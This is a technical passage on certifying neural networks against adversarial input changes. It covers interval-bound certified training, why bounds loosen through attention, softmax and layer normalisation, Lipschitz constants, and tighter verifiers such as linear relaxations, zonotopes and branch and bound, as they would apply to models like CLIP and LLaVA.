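### Training a network to keep its bounds tight

Gowal and colleagues get useful bounds by training the network to have them, an approach called certified training. For each training picture, they compute the interval bounds and build the worst set of scores that the bounds allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. The quantity to minimise is

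$$L=\kappa\,\ell(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\epsilon),y),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $z$ holds the ordinary scores, $\hat z(\epsilon)$ holds the worst-case scores and $y$ is the correct class. The first term rewards correct answers and the second rewards answers that stay correct under the bounds. Because IBP is cheap, this adds little to the cost of training. On a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. A more elaborate bounding method took two minutes.

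At the start of training, the bounds are so wide that the second term gives little guidance. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with $\kappa=1$ and $\epsilon=0$, which is ordinary training, then slowly lower $\kappa$ to 1/2 and raise $\epsilon$ to its target. On CIFAR-10, raising $\epsilon$ took 150 passes through the data. Morawiecki and colleagues found training sensitive to this schedule. When they raised $\epsilon$ two and a half times faster on MNIST, training failed to converge. In a run on CIFAR-10 with the original schedule, ordinary error fell quickly to about 20%, but for more than 100 passes the network could not certify any test images. They made training more stable by adding a penalty on the width of the intervals in every layer.

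Certified training also lowers ordinary accuracy, and the analysis by Mao and colleagues suggests why. For two affine layers, the IBP bounds are exact only if no two terms summed in any entry of $W_2W_1$ have opposite signs. If no weight is zero, only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs in a $d$ by $d$ product matrix can then be chosen independently, which is 2,047 out of about a million when $d$ is 1,024. Each sign determines whether raising a given input raises or lowers a given output, so a network with exact bounds can represent far fewer combinations of these effects. In experiments on ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues found that IBP training brings the bounds close to exact and that this lowers ordinary accuracy.

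In the first results, Gowal and colleagues raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 80.7% to 92.0% at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 from 21.8% to 32.0% at 8/255. An exact solver produced these figures, but IBP alone certified 31.6% on the same CIFAR-10 network, so training had made the simple bounds almost as good as exact ones. The gap was larger at the smaller radius of 2/255, where IBP certified 44.1% and the solver certified 50.0%.

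Their largest experiment used ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes and a radius of 1/255, a single brightness step. The network had 8 million parameters and 1.8 million neurons. It classified 16.0% of unattacked pictures correctly, compared with 51.2% after ordinary training, a loss of more than two thirds. Its certified accuracy was 6.1%, far above the 0.1% that a constant answer would achieve, and nobody had formally certified any ImageNet model against such changes before.

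### Results since then

Newer methods use the interval bounds more sparingly. They combine IBP with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. An attack finds one bad input and so gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while IBP gives an upper bound. The simplest combination is a weighted average of the two,

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

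This average is not a bound, but it doesn't need to be one, because a separate verifier produces the certificates after training. The best value of $\alpha$ can be small. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. As they lowered $\alpha$, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose up to a point and then dropped sharply.

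Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same design that has already been adversarially trained. Melis and colleagues train the new network to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities even on attacked images. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains it to reproduce the teacher's internal vectors instead. The table compares plain IBP training with these two methods. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent, except in the last column, which gives the teacher's ordinary accuracy. The first five rows come from Melis and colleagues. In the last row, the plain IBP result comes from Gowal and colleagues and the other figures come from De Palma.

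| Test set and L-infinity radius | Plain IBP training | IBP with a teacher | Teacher, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 / 98.3 | 99.3 / 98.5 | 99.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 98.9 / 94.0 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 73.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 | 46.8 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 16.0 / 6.1 | 28.6 / 14.1 | 40.3 |

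There has been real progress at small radii, but at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy has risen by less than four points since 2018, and almost all of that gain came from better tuning of plain IBP. It is still unclear which of the two teacher methods is better. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues' certified accuracy is at most half a point above De Palma's, and De Palma's average over six training runs at 8/255 is uncertain by half a point. The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.4%, from SortNet, a network designed to limit how much it can magnify a change in its input.

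Smoothing can also be compared with IBP in the L-infinity norm, because an L2 radius of 1.52 covers every change of up to 1/255 per colour value in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of full-size ImageNet pictures at an L2 radius of 1.5, about twice De Palma's share on the reduced pictures. The comparison is rough, because the pictures differ in size and the smoothing certificates hold only with high probability, but it suggests that IBP has no clear advantage on ImageNet even in the norm that suits it best.

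The newer certificates also require much more computation than two runs of the network. Both 2026 methods use branch and bound, which splits a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative into two cases and computes tighter bounds for each. De Palma allows up to ten minutes per image. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports using machines with four Nvidia H100 GPUs each for this kind of verification, although CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

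The networks have hardly grown. Gowal and colleagues' largest network had 17 million parameters and was used on the smaller images. The main experiments in both 2026 papers use a seven-layer convolutional network, and De Palma tested only one of his four training methods on the reduced ImageNet because of the computation required. Le and colleagues say current verification tools can handle networks with "millions of parameters". Adding layers would probably not help much, since Mao and colleagues found that widening networks improved certified accuracy but deepening them did not.

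### Limits that no training can remove

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) asked whether better training could ever close the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. Their main theorem concerns three points on a line. For any ReLU network that classifies these points, regardless of its number of layers and neurons, there is a valid robustness requirement that intervals cannot prove. A network with one hidden layer can meet every valid requirement for these points, so the limit lies in the interval proof.

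A second theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and gives numbers. Place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and ask for a proof that the answer stays correct within a distance $\alpha$ of each point, where $\alpha$ is at most 1. Intervals cannot provide this proof for any such network once the number of points reaches

$$\left\lceil \frac{2}{\alpha}\right\rceil+5.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, nine points are already too many, although neighbouring regions are still a full unit apart. Adding neurons does not help.

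Mirman and colleagues argue that these results help to explain the low certified accuracies seen in practice, but that probably claims too much for deep networks. The three-point theorem requires proofs for regions that extend right up to the boundary between classes, and the second theorem does not apply to networks with more than one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that networks with useful interval bounds can approximate other functions. The theorems therefore prove that intervals have inherent limits, but not that 36% is the limit for CIFAR-10.

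### What follows for pretrained models

The public versions of CLIP and LLaVA were trained without an interval term. Evidence from much smaller networks suggests that this alone rules out useful bounds. De Palma ran branch and bound on the teacher networks, which had been trained to resist attacks but not to have tight bounds. Of the first 500 test images, the verifier certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none at 8/255 and none on the reduced ImageNet, but 17.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Melis and colleagues reported a certified rate of about zero for their own teachers on every test set, but they tried only ten images for each. All these networks had seven layers, and branch and bound gives much tighter bounds than plain IBP. A pretrained vision-language model has many more layers and usually no training against attacks.

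Le and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. The certified bound on their large model's average pixel error was above 1. After they trained the model with a penalty on its sensitivity to its input, the bound fell to 0.08, and the model became certifiable for the first time.

Certified training could start from CLIP's finished weights instead of random ones, since the warm-up begins with ordinary training anyway. But the later stages change weights throughout the network, and keeping CLIP's broad abilities would probably require data as varied as the original 400 million image-text pairs. CIFAR-10, by comparison, has 50,000 training images. This would in effect repeat the pretraining, with each step taking more than twice as long if the timings on MNIST carry over. LLaVA's language model would have to go through the same process. Using the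 finished CLIP as a teacher would not avoid the problem, because the new network would still have to learn from a large set of images with the interval term in place. De Palma also found that teachers without adversarial training gave worse results.

Gowal and colleagues, De Palma, and Melis and colleagues trained only image classifiers, and Huang and colleagues trained only text classifiers. None attempted to train a vision-language model, which would also require interval rules for the products and the softmax in attention.

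## What goes wrong when intervals pass through attention?

Interval rules for attention take as little compute as those for other layers. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented what they believe was the first method for verifying transformers and compared it with plain intervals. The interval rules are sound, but each ignores some connection between the numbers it combines. Attention has many such connections, because its queries, keys and values come from the same tokens and its weights must add up to 1.

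### Queries times keys

An attention score is a sum of products, one for each entry of the query and key. Suppose a query entry lies between $l_q$ and $u_q$ and a key entry between $l_k$ and $u_k$. With one factor fixed, the product changes linearly with the other, so its extremes always lie at one of four corners:

$$\min\{l_ql_k,\,l_qu_k,\,u_ql_k,\,u_qu_k\}\ \le\ qk\ \le\ \max\{l_ql_k,\,l_qu_k,\,u_ql_k,\,u_qu_k\}.$$

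If a query entry lies between −1 and 2 and a key entry between 3 and 4, the products of their endpoints are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the product of the entries lies between −4 and 8. The method bounds the score by adding up the lower bounds and upper bounds of all the products separately, then dividing both sums by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

The four-corner rule treats the query and the key as independent, but in self-attention they are not, so the rule's bounds can be looser than necessary. For example, suppose a token attends to itself, and its query and key are both the same number $x$, between −1 and 1. Their product is $x^2$, which cannot be negative, but the rule gives a range from −1 to 1 because one corner combines $x=-1$ in the query with $x=1$ in the key.

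Summing the products loosens the bound further. Interval arithmetic assumes the worst case for each product separately, but all the entries of a key come from one token vector, and an attacker may be unable to push them all to their worst values at once. Suppose a query and a key each have 64 entries, as in the original transformer, and every entry is 1 or −1, with signs such that the products add up to 0. If every entry can move by 1/16, each product can move by about 1/8 and the sum by 8. After division by $\sqrt{64}=8$, the interval for the score runs from −1 to 1.

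### The softmax over 576 image tokens

A token's attention weight rises with its own score and falls when any other score rises. Its smallest possible value therefore combines its own lowest score with the highest scores of all the others, and its largest value combines the opposite extremes. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, state this rule for sparsemax, a piecewise linear substitute for softmax. For softmax it gives

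$$\underline{w_j}=\frac{e^{l_j}}{e^{l_j}+\sum_{i\neq j}e^{u_i}},\qquad \overline{w_j}=\frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_j}+\sum_{i\neq j}e^{l_i}},$$

where $l_j$ and $u_j$ are now the bounds on score $j$.

Suppose that for some query all 576 image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 have a score of 0, so that each has a weight of 1/576, or about 0.0017. If every score can move by 1, each weight lies between

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+575\,e}\approx 0.00024\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e}{e+575\,e^{-1}}\approx 0.0127.$$

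Both bounds are exact for any single weight, since the scores can reach the values that produce them. But the 576 upper bounds add up to about 7.3 and the lower bounds to about 0.14, whereas real weights always add up to 1. If one token has a weight of 0.0127, the others must add up to 0.9873, but separate intervals don't include this constraint.

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of uncertainty. When there are many tokens and each score can move by $a$, the sum of the upper bounds is close to $e^{2a}$, so it grows exponentially with $a$.

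| Each score is 0, give or take | Smallest weight | Largest weight | Sum of the 576 largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0014 | 0.0021 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.00064 | 0.0047 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.00024 | 0.0127 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 0.00003 | 0.0867 | 50 |

A verifier that splits softmax into simpler steps can produce even looser bounds. Shi and colleagues bound the exponentials first, then their sum, then the reciprocal of the sum, and then the product of reciprocal and exponential. With plain intervals, this order doesn't account for a token's own exponential also appearing in the sum. For the 576 equal scores the difference is negligible. But if one token has a score of 10 and the others have 0, again give or take 1, the stepwise calculation gives an upper bound of 7.2 on the leading token's weight, while the direct rule keeps it below 1.

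### Weights times values

Attention multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products, and the interval method applies the four-corner rule again to bound each product. Because the weights add up to 1, the true output is a weighted average of the values, but the interval method doesn't use this fact. If all 576 tokens have the value 5, the output is 5 whatever the scores are, but the intervals from the example above allow anything from 0.7 to 36.5.

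In a less artificial case, half of the tokens have value 1 and the other half have value −1, and the unperturbed output is 0. The true maximum for these score intervals is about 0.76, which an attacker would reach if they could raise every score in the first half by 1 and lower the others by 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3.59. Capping the result at the largest value would reduce the bound to 1, which is much better but still an overestimate.

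In self-attention the values are uncertain too, and each patch's value comes from the same vector as its key. A pixel change that raises the patch's weight therefore also changes its value in a particular way. The interval method ignores this link and computes its bounds as if an attacker could choose the worst weight and the worst value separately. The network then adds the attention output to the layer's input, and the method adds their intervals as if the output did not depend on the input.

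### Layer normalisation

Most transformers today normalise every token vector before each attention layer. For a vector with $d$ entries and mean $\mu$, layer normalisation computes

$$y_i=g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^2+\epsilon_s}}+b_i.$$

The network learns $g_i$ and $b_i$, and $\epsilon_s$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator is roughly the standard deviation of the entries, so an attacker who changes the entries also changes the denominator. If the denominator's lower bound is close to zero, the bounds on the result become very large.

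If half the entries of a long vector are 1, half are −1, and each can move by up to 0.6, then interval bound propagation bounds a positive entry's difference from the mean between −0.2 and 2.2. This range includes 0, so the lower bound on the squared difference is 0. The same holds for the negative entries, so the lower bound on the whole sum of squares is also 0. With $\epsilon_s=10^{-5}$, a common choice, the denominator could then be as small as 0.0032 and a normalised entry as large as 700. The positive entries actually stay at or above 0.4 and the negative ones at or below −0.4, so the standard deviation never falls below 0.4 and no normalised entry exceeds about 4. The bounds are loose because the method does not account for the fact that the entries cannot all equal the mean at once, or that the numerator and denominator depend on the same entries.

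Shi and colleagues tested how much the division in layer normalisation matters, using linear bounds that are tighter than intervals. They trained small transformers to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive, then let an attacker change the vector of one word. With standard layer normalisation, a one-layer model had an average certified L2 radius of 0.019. When they left out the division and kept only the mean subtraction, the radius was 0.483 and accuracy hardly changed (91.5% instead of 91.7%). But the two models work on different scales. The nearest word replacement that changed the answer was at an average distance of 15.4 in the standard model and 1.0 in the modified one. Relative to those distances, the certified radius rose from 0.13% to 48%, a proportionally larger improvement than in the raw radii.

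Liao and colleagues leave out the division for the same reason. Trained CLIP and LLaVA models contain it, and removing it would change every later layer's input, so they would need retraining. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) describes RMSNorm, a simpler variant used in recent large language models. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean but still divides by the length of the vector, so the denominator remains uncertain.

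### How fast the radii shrink

Shi and colleagues also certified transformers of one to three layers with plain intervals. The normalisation in these models left out division, the step that loosens the bounds most. The table gives the certified radius for a change to the most sensitive word, averaged over ten sentences from each test set. The second set, SST, contains sentences labelled positive or negative.

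| Layers | Yelp | SST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00014 | 0.00024 |
| 2 | 0.00000014 | 0.00000036 |
| 3 | 0.00000000043 | 0.00000000057 |

Each additional layer divides the certified radius by a factor between about 300 and 1,000. In the three-layer Yelp model, the nearest word replacement that changed the answer was at an L2 distance of 0.83, about two billion times the certified radius. 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart, so rounding would often erase a change as small as the certified radius.

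These models were trained in the ordinary way, and adding an interval term to the loss would probably have tightened the bounds, as it does in convolutional networks. But the test was also mild. Only one word could change, whereas an attacker who alters a whole picture given to LLaVA-1.5 changes all 576 image tokens, and that model's image encoder has 24 layers. Shi and colleagues did not try large pretrained models such as BERT, a widely used text encoder, because they considered such models too difficult to verify tightly.

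### Cross-attention with a fixed prompt

With a fixed list of labels, CLIP's final comparison is only a linear classifier, so all the difficulties above arise in the self-attention of its image encoder.

A model with cross-attention layers, such as Flamingo, has an advantage at the first of them. If the attacker can change only the image, the text vectors that reach this layer are exactly known, and so are the queries. The score of image token $j$ is then a linear function of its key, and its radius follows from the ordinary rule for affine layers:

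$$r(s_j)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_i |q_i|\,r(k_{j,i}).$$

In the example with 64 entries, fixing the query reduces the uncertainty of the score from 1 to 0.5. This lowers the sum of the upper bounds on the attention weights from 7.3 to 2.7, as the softmax table shows. Interval propagation still loses the same connections between values in the softmax and the weighted sum. Having fewer image tokens makes little difference. With Flamingo's 64 image vectors and scores that can move by 1, the upper bounds would still add up to 6.7.

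The output of this layer feeds into the text vectors, so they become intervals too. At the next cross-attention layer, both queries and keys are intervals, and the four-corner rule is needed again. The text intervals widen with every layer, but part of the benefit remains because the image vectors in this design stay the same from layer to layer, so their intervals do not widen.

LLaVA places the image tokens in the language model's own sequence, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which Castin and colleagues call masked self-attention. Text before the image therefore stays exactly known in every layer. Text after the image has exact queries in the first layer, like the text in Flamingo, but attending to the image tokens there makes it uncertain in all later layers. The image tokens have uncertain queries and keys from the start.

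Generating a reply adds to the problem. If the bounds on the next-token scores leave only one possible token, the model's next input is known exactly, although its representation still becomes uncertain when it attends to the image. If several tokens are possible, the verifier has to either follow every possible continuation or draw one box around all the candidates' vectors. The box then becomes an uncertain input for every token that follows.

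### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Another way to obtain a certificate is to bound how strongly a network can magnify any change. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if $K$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs. If a class leads by 0.3 and $K$ is the constant of that lead, no change smaller than $0.3/K$ can overturn it. For networks made of affine layers and ReLU, multiplying the constants of the layers always gives a finite upper bound.

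Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their argument is simplest when each token is a single number and the query, key and value of a token all equal that number. Take three tokens with the values 0, $t$ and $-t$. The query of the first token is 0, so all its scores are 0, its weights are equal and its output is the mean, which is also 0. Now move this token to a small value $\delta$. Its scores for the other two become $\delta t$ and $-\delta t$, and its output becomes

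$$\frac{\delta+t\,(e^{\delta t}-e^{-\delta t})}{1+e^{\delta t}+e^{-\delta t}}.$$

For $t=10$, a move of 0.1 changes the output by 5.8. For $t=100$, a move of only 0.01 changes it by 57.5. In general, the slope of the output at this point is the variance of the tokens plus $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. The slope is unbounded because the variance is.

The growth with $t^2$ arises because the spread of the tokens enters twice, first when a change in the query is multiplied by the keys to give a change in the scores, and again when the resulting change in the weights is multiplied by the values. Softmax alone shrinks changes, at least halving their L2 size, as Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) show in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*. The slope that Kim and colleagues calculated proves that no constant exists. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review,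 instead explains the missing constant by citing known upper bounds that grow with the size of the input, which is not proof because those bounds might be loose.

The theorem does not show that transformers are impossible to certify. Intervals need no Lipschitz constant and give finite bounds for attention on any finite box. As Kim and colleagues point out, attention also has a finite constant whenever its inputs are bounded, though the constant may be too large to be useful. Normalisation provides such a limit. After it, every token vector has a length of at most some $R$ that depends only on the network's parameters. For $n$ tokens and one attention head, Castin and colleagues prove that the constant is at most

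$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|_2\,\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2\,R^4\,(4n+1)+n}.$$

Here $V$ is the matrix that produces the values, $A$ combines the query and key matrices, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Measurements by Castin and colleagues on the language models BERT and GPT-2 imply that $\|A\|_2R^2$ is at least of the order of 100. With that value, 576 tokens and $\|V\|_2=1$, the bound is about 8,300. A lead of 0.3 directly after such a layer would certify a radius of 0.00004, and further layers would multiply the bound again.

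The bound is pessimistic, but the true constant also grows with the number of tokens. If $V$ leaves vectors unchanged, Castin and colleagues' lower bound gives a constant of at least 12 for 576 tokens. They also measured the slope of attention layers in BERT on passages of up to 100 tokens, where it grew roughly with the fourth root of the length. On inputs they built to be difficult, it grew with the square root, as in the bound. The slope at one input is not a certificate, because it may be much steeper elsewhere in the permitted region.

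Yudin and colleagues give a bound on the slope that also depends on the attention weights. One factor in the bound is small both when one token receives nearly all the weight and when many tokens share it equally. For 576 equal weights, the factor is 1/576. A certificate has to bound this factor for every input in the region. If all we know is that each weight is below 0.0127, as in the earlier example, their formula allows a factor of up to 0.0127, about seven times the value for equal weights.

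The normalisation that keeps attention's Lipschitz constant finite can itself magnify changes strongly. Kim and colleagues prove a finite bound on the Lipschitz constant of layer normalisation, though they call the bound loose. In the L-infinity norm, with $\epsilon_s=10^{-5}$, 1,024 entries and every $g_i$ equal to 1, the bound is about 324,000. Their formula for the slope shows that the true constant is at least 630, a value the layer reaches when all entries of a vector are equal. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, reports no known transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

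## Which tighter relaxations and redesigned networks have been proposed?

Interval bounds do badly on attention because they ignore dependencies between the values they combine. Some researchers have proposed bounds that keep more of these dependencies, and others have redesigned the network so that simple bounds are tight enough. The tighter bounds work on an already trained network, but in tests on small text transformers the certified radius still shrank with every added layer. One redesigned network has reached two billion parameters, but it contains no attention.

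### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation bounds every value in the network by two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. If two neurons both compute $x_1-x_2$, the verifier stores this formula for each, and subtracting one from the other gives exactly 0. Intervals gave a range from −0.4 to 0.4 in the same example. The verifier turns the formulas into numbers only when it needs them. If a value is at least $a\cdot x+c$ and no input may move by more than $\epsilon$ from $x_0$, its guaranteed minimum is

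$$a\cdot x_0-\epsilon\sum_i|a_i|+c.$$

Affine layers lose nothing in this process, but a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative does. For an input $z$ between $l$ and $u$, Le and colleagues give the bounds

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

For an input between −1 and 3, intervals allow every point in a rectangle of area 12. The two lines with $\alpha=1$ leave a triangle of area 2. α-CROWN tunes the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient descent to tighten the bounds further, which requires another full round of bound computation for each adjustment.

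Attention also needs linear bounds for products. Shi and colleagues derived them in closed form for their 2020 transformer verifier. If $x$ is at least $l_x$ and $y$ is at least $l_y$, then $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives the lower bound, and a similar step gives the upper one:

$$l_y x+l_x y-l_xl_y\ \le\ xy\ \le\ u_y x+l_x y-l_xu_y.$$

These linear bounds can be looser than intervals for a single product. If a query and a key are the same number $x$, between −1 and 1, the lower bound becomes $-2x-1$, which can be as low as −3. Intervals give −1, and the true minimum is 0. Linear bounds do better over a whole network because the verifier carries the formulas forward, so terms can still cancel in later layers.

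The table shows how much this helped on the small text classifiers for which interval bounds certified almost nothing. It lists the average certified L2 radius for a change to the most sensitive word and, in brackets, that radius as a share of the distance to the nearest word replacement that changed the answer.

| Layers | Yelp | SST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.384 (55%) | 0.418 (75%) |
| 2 | 0.116 (15%) | 0.305 (59%) |
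| 3 | 0.042 (5%) | 0.169 (34%) |

With three layers, the radius on Yelp is about 100 million times the one from intervals, but it still shrinks by a factor of about three with each added layer. If that rate continued, a transformer with 24 layers, like LLaVA's image encoder, would have a radius about 100 billion times smaller than a one-layer model. At the slower rate on SST, the factor would be about 30,000. Three layers are far too few to predict the radius at 24, but at either rate it would be very small.

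Computation is the other obstacle. The tightest linear bounds come from a backward pass, which starts at a late layer and substitutes the bounds of each earlier layer until only the input remains. In attention, every output token depends on every input token, so the verifier has to store coefficients for every pair of tokens. Shi and colleagues avoid this by handling attention layers in a forward pass, which expresses the bounds on each value as functions of the changed words. The backward pass for the other layers then stops at the nearest attention layer and uses those functions to write its bounds in terms of the input.

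For $n$ tokens, mixing the forward and backward methods reduces the number of coefficient matrices by a factor of about $n$. On a reduced Yelp model, the mixed method certified an average L2 radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds. A purely backward method certified 0.947 but took 140 seconds, while a purely forward method took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599.

The saving depends on the attacker changing only a few words, so that each function has few inputs, but an attacker who alters a picture can change every patch. One layer of LLaVA-1.5's image encoder holds 576 tokens with 1,024 entries each. Bounding each entry above and below with linear functions of all 338,688 colour values would take about 400 billion coefficients, or 1.6 terabytes at four bytes each. A verifier could save memory by processing the entries in batches, but it would still have to compute all the coefficients.

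### Zonotopes and curved bounds for softmax

Another way to keep dependencies is to give different values shared sources of uncertainty. A zonotope, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it, is the set of points reached from a centre $c$ by moving any amount between −1 and 1 along each of several directions, called generators:

$$\{\,c+G\nu:\ \nu_i\in[-1,1]\,\}.$$

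The columns of $G$ are the generators. Two neurons that depend on the same pixel share the same $\nu_i$, so their shared uncertainty cancels when the network subtracts one from the other. Zonotopes can also bound squares tightly. If $x=\nu$, then $x^2=\nu^2$ lies between 0 and 1, and a verifier that checks for squares can use this exact range.

Each non-linear step adds new generators to cover its approximation error, so larger networks produce more generators. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that verifiers therefore merge or remove some generators to stay fast, which loses some of the connections.

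DeepT (Bonaert et al., 2021) applies zonotopes to transformers. According to Liao and colleagues, it reduces the number of generators and adds the constraint that the attention weights sum to 1, which interval bounds leave out.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, tightened the softmax step itself by using curves instead of straight lines. One of their two approaches starts from the identity

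$$w_j=\exp\!\Big(s_j-\log\sum_l e^{s_l}\Big).$$

A curved lower bound can follow the exponential function exactly. Between −1 and 1, the straight line that touches $e^x$ at 0 is also a valid lower bound, but it falls to 0 at $x=-1$, where the true value is 0.37. Wei and colleagues show that their bounds are tighter than earlier linear ones, in some cases by proof and in others by numerical comparison. To use them, the verifier has to solve a convex optimisation problem instead of only substituting one linear formula into another.

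### Splitting a hard problem into easier ones

Branch and bound, which De Palma and Melis and colleagues used on their seven-layer networks, can tighten any of these bounds. The verifier keeps splitting ranges inside the network until it has certified every part or runs out of time.

Earlier tools used branch-and-bound mainly for ReLU, which is linear on each side of 0. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended it to products, divisions, exponentials and other operations. Its method, GenBaB, also improves the linear bounds for products by taking a weighted average of two equally good lower bounds for $xy$, with weights chosen to tighten the final result. For $x^2$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, each bound alone gives a minimum of −3, but their equal average gives −1. Splitting the range at 0 then gives the exact minimum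 of 0 on both sides.

Every split can double the number of cases, so the choice of where to split matters. GenBaB estimates the benefit of each candidate split from linear bounds saved during the first attempt, without recomputing the whole network. It takes the split points from a table built once per model. Building the table took 746 seconds for a vision transformer.

Shi, Jin and colleagues trained four small vision transformers on attacked images and tested them on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity radius of 1/255 and a time limit of five minutes per image. Before the test, they removed every image that a basic linear method could certify and every image on which an attack succeeded. The table shows how many of the remaining images each method certified.

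| Vision transformer | Images left | DeepT | Tuned linear bounds, no splitting | Splitting at ReLU only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

The test left out the easy images, so these counts are not certified accuracies, and DeepT's near-zero scores do not mean that it fails on most images. Splitting still gave a large gain, from 22 of 300 hard images certified with tuned linear bounds to 242 with GenBaB. But splitting only at ReLUs certified 235, so the new splits in attention and the other operations added just seven. ReLU was probably the main remaining source of looseness in these shallow networks. The result is weak evidence about deep transformers, where errors from many attention layers accumulate.

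Shi, Jin and colleagues also ran GenBaB on three networks from Wei and colleagues' work, each with a single self-attention layer. On 500 MNIST images with a radius of 0.02, GenBaB certified 450 images for the smallest network and 232 for the largest, compared with 406 and 206 for Wei and colleagues' curved softmax bounds. Attacks failed on 482 images for the largest network, so GenBaB left more than half of these undecided even with only one attention layer. Tuned linear bounds without splitting certified more images than the curved bounds on the two smaller networks, but only 176 on the largest.

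GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2023 and 2024 editions of VNN-COMP, an international verification competition in which every tool checks the same networks and properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes results for seven tools on fifteen consecutive Tiny ImageNet problems, which use images of 64 by 64 pixels. The most successful tool decided thirteen, taking between about 8 and 39 seconds on each. No tool decided the other two, and four tools decided none of the fifteen.

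Comparisons between tools can also expose errors in the verifiers. On one MNIST network, another group had reported certificates for 96 of 100 images, but Shi, Jin and colleagues found attacks showing that at most 92 were robust, so at least four of the certificates appear to be wrong. Deterministic methods have no sampling error, but their certificates still depend on correct software.

Better bounds cannot certify a fragile network. Shi, Jin and colleagues trained on attacked images because networks trained without them are so easy to attack that they can be verified only at much smaller radii.

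### Exact answers for a modified transformer

Liao and colleagues avoided approximation altogether, but they had to replace the network's softmax with sparsemax, which gives some tokens a weight of exactly 0. To compute the weights, the network sorts the scores to find a threshold $\tau$, subtracts it from each score and replaces negative results with 0. This threshold makes the weights add up to 1. For example, scores of 1, 0.5 and −1 give $\tau=0.25$ and weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

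All these steps can be written as linear equations and inequalities with some yes-or-no variables, plus quadratic constraints for the products of queries and keys. A general-purpose solver then searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the answer. If it finishes, it gives the exact size of that change rather than a lower bound. Liao and colleagues made the solver about ten times faster by searching small distances first and using intervals to narrow the possible values.

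The method was applied to a system that uses recent driving data to predict whether a car is about to leave its lane. The transformers tended to be more accurate but less robust than ordinary feed-forward networks of similar size. Because the distances are exact, loose bounds cannot explain the difference in robustness.

The number of binary variables makes the method impractical for large models. Sorting $n$ scores takes $n^2$ of them, one for each combination of a score and a position in the order. For LLaVA's 576 image tokens, that is 331,776 variables for one query and about 191 million for all the queries in a single attention head. CLIP and LLaVA also use softmax, and replacing it with sparsemax would mean retraining them.

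### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

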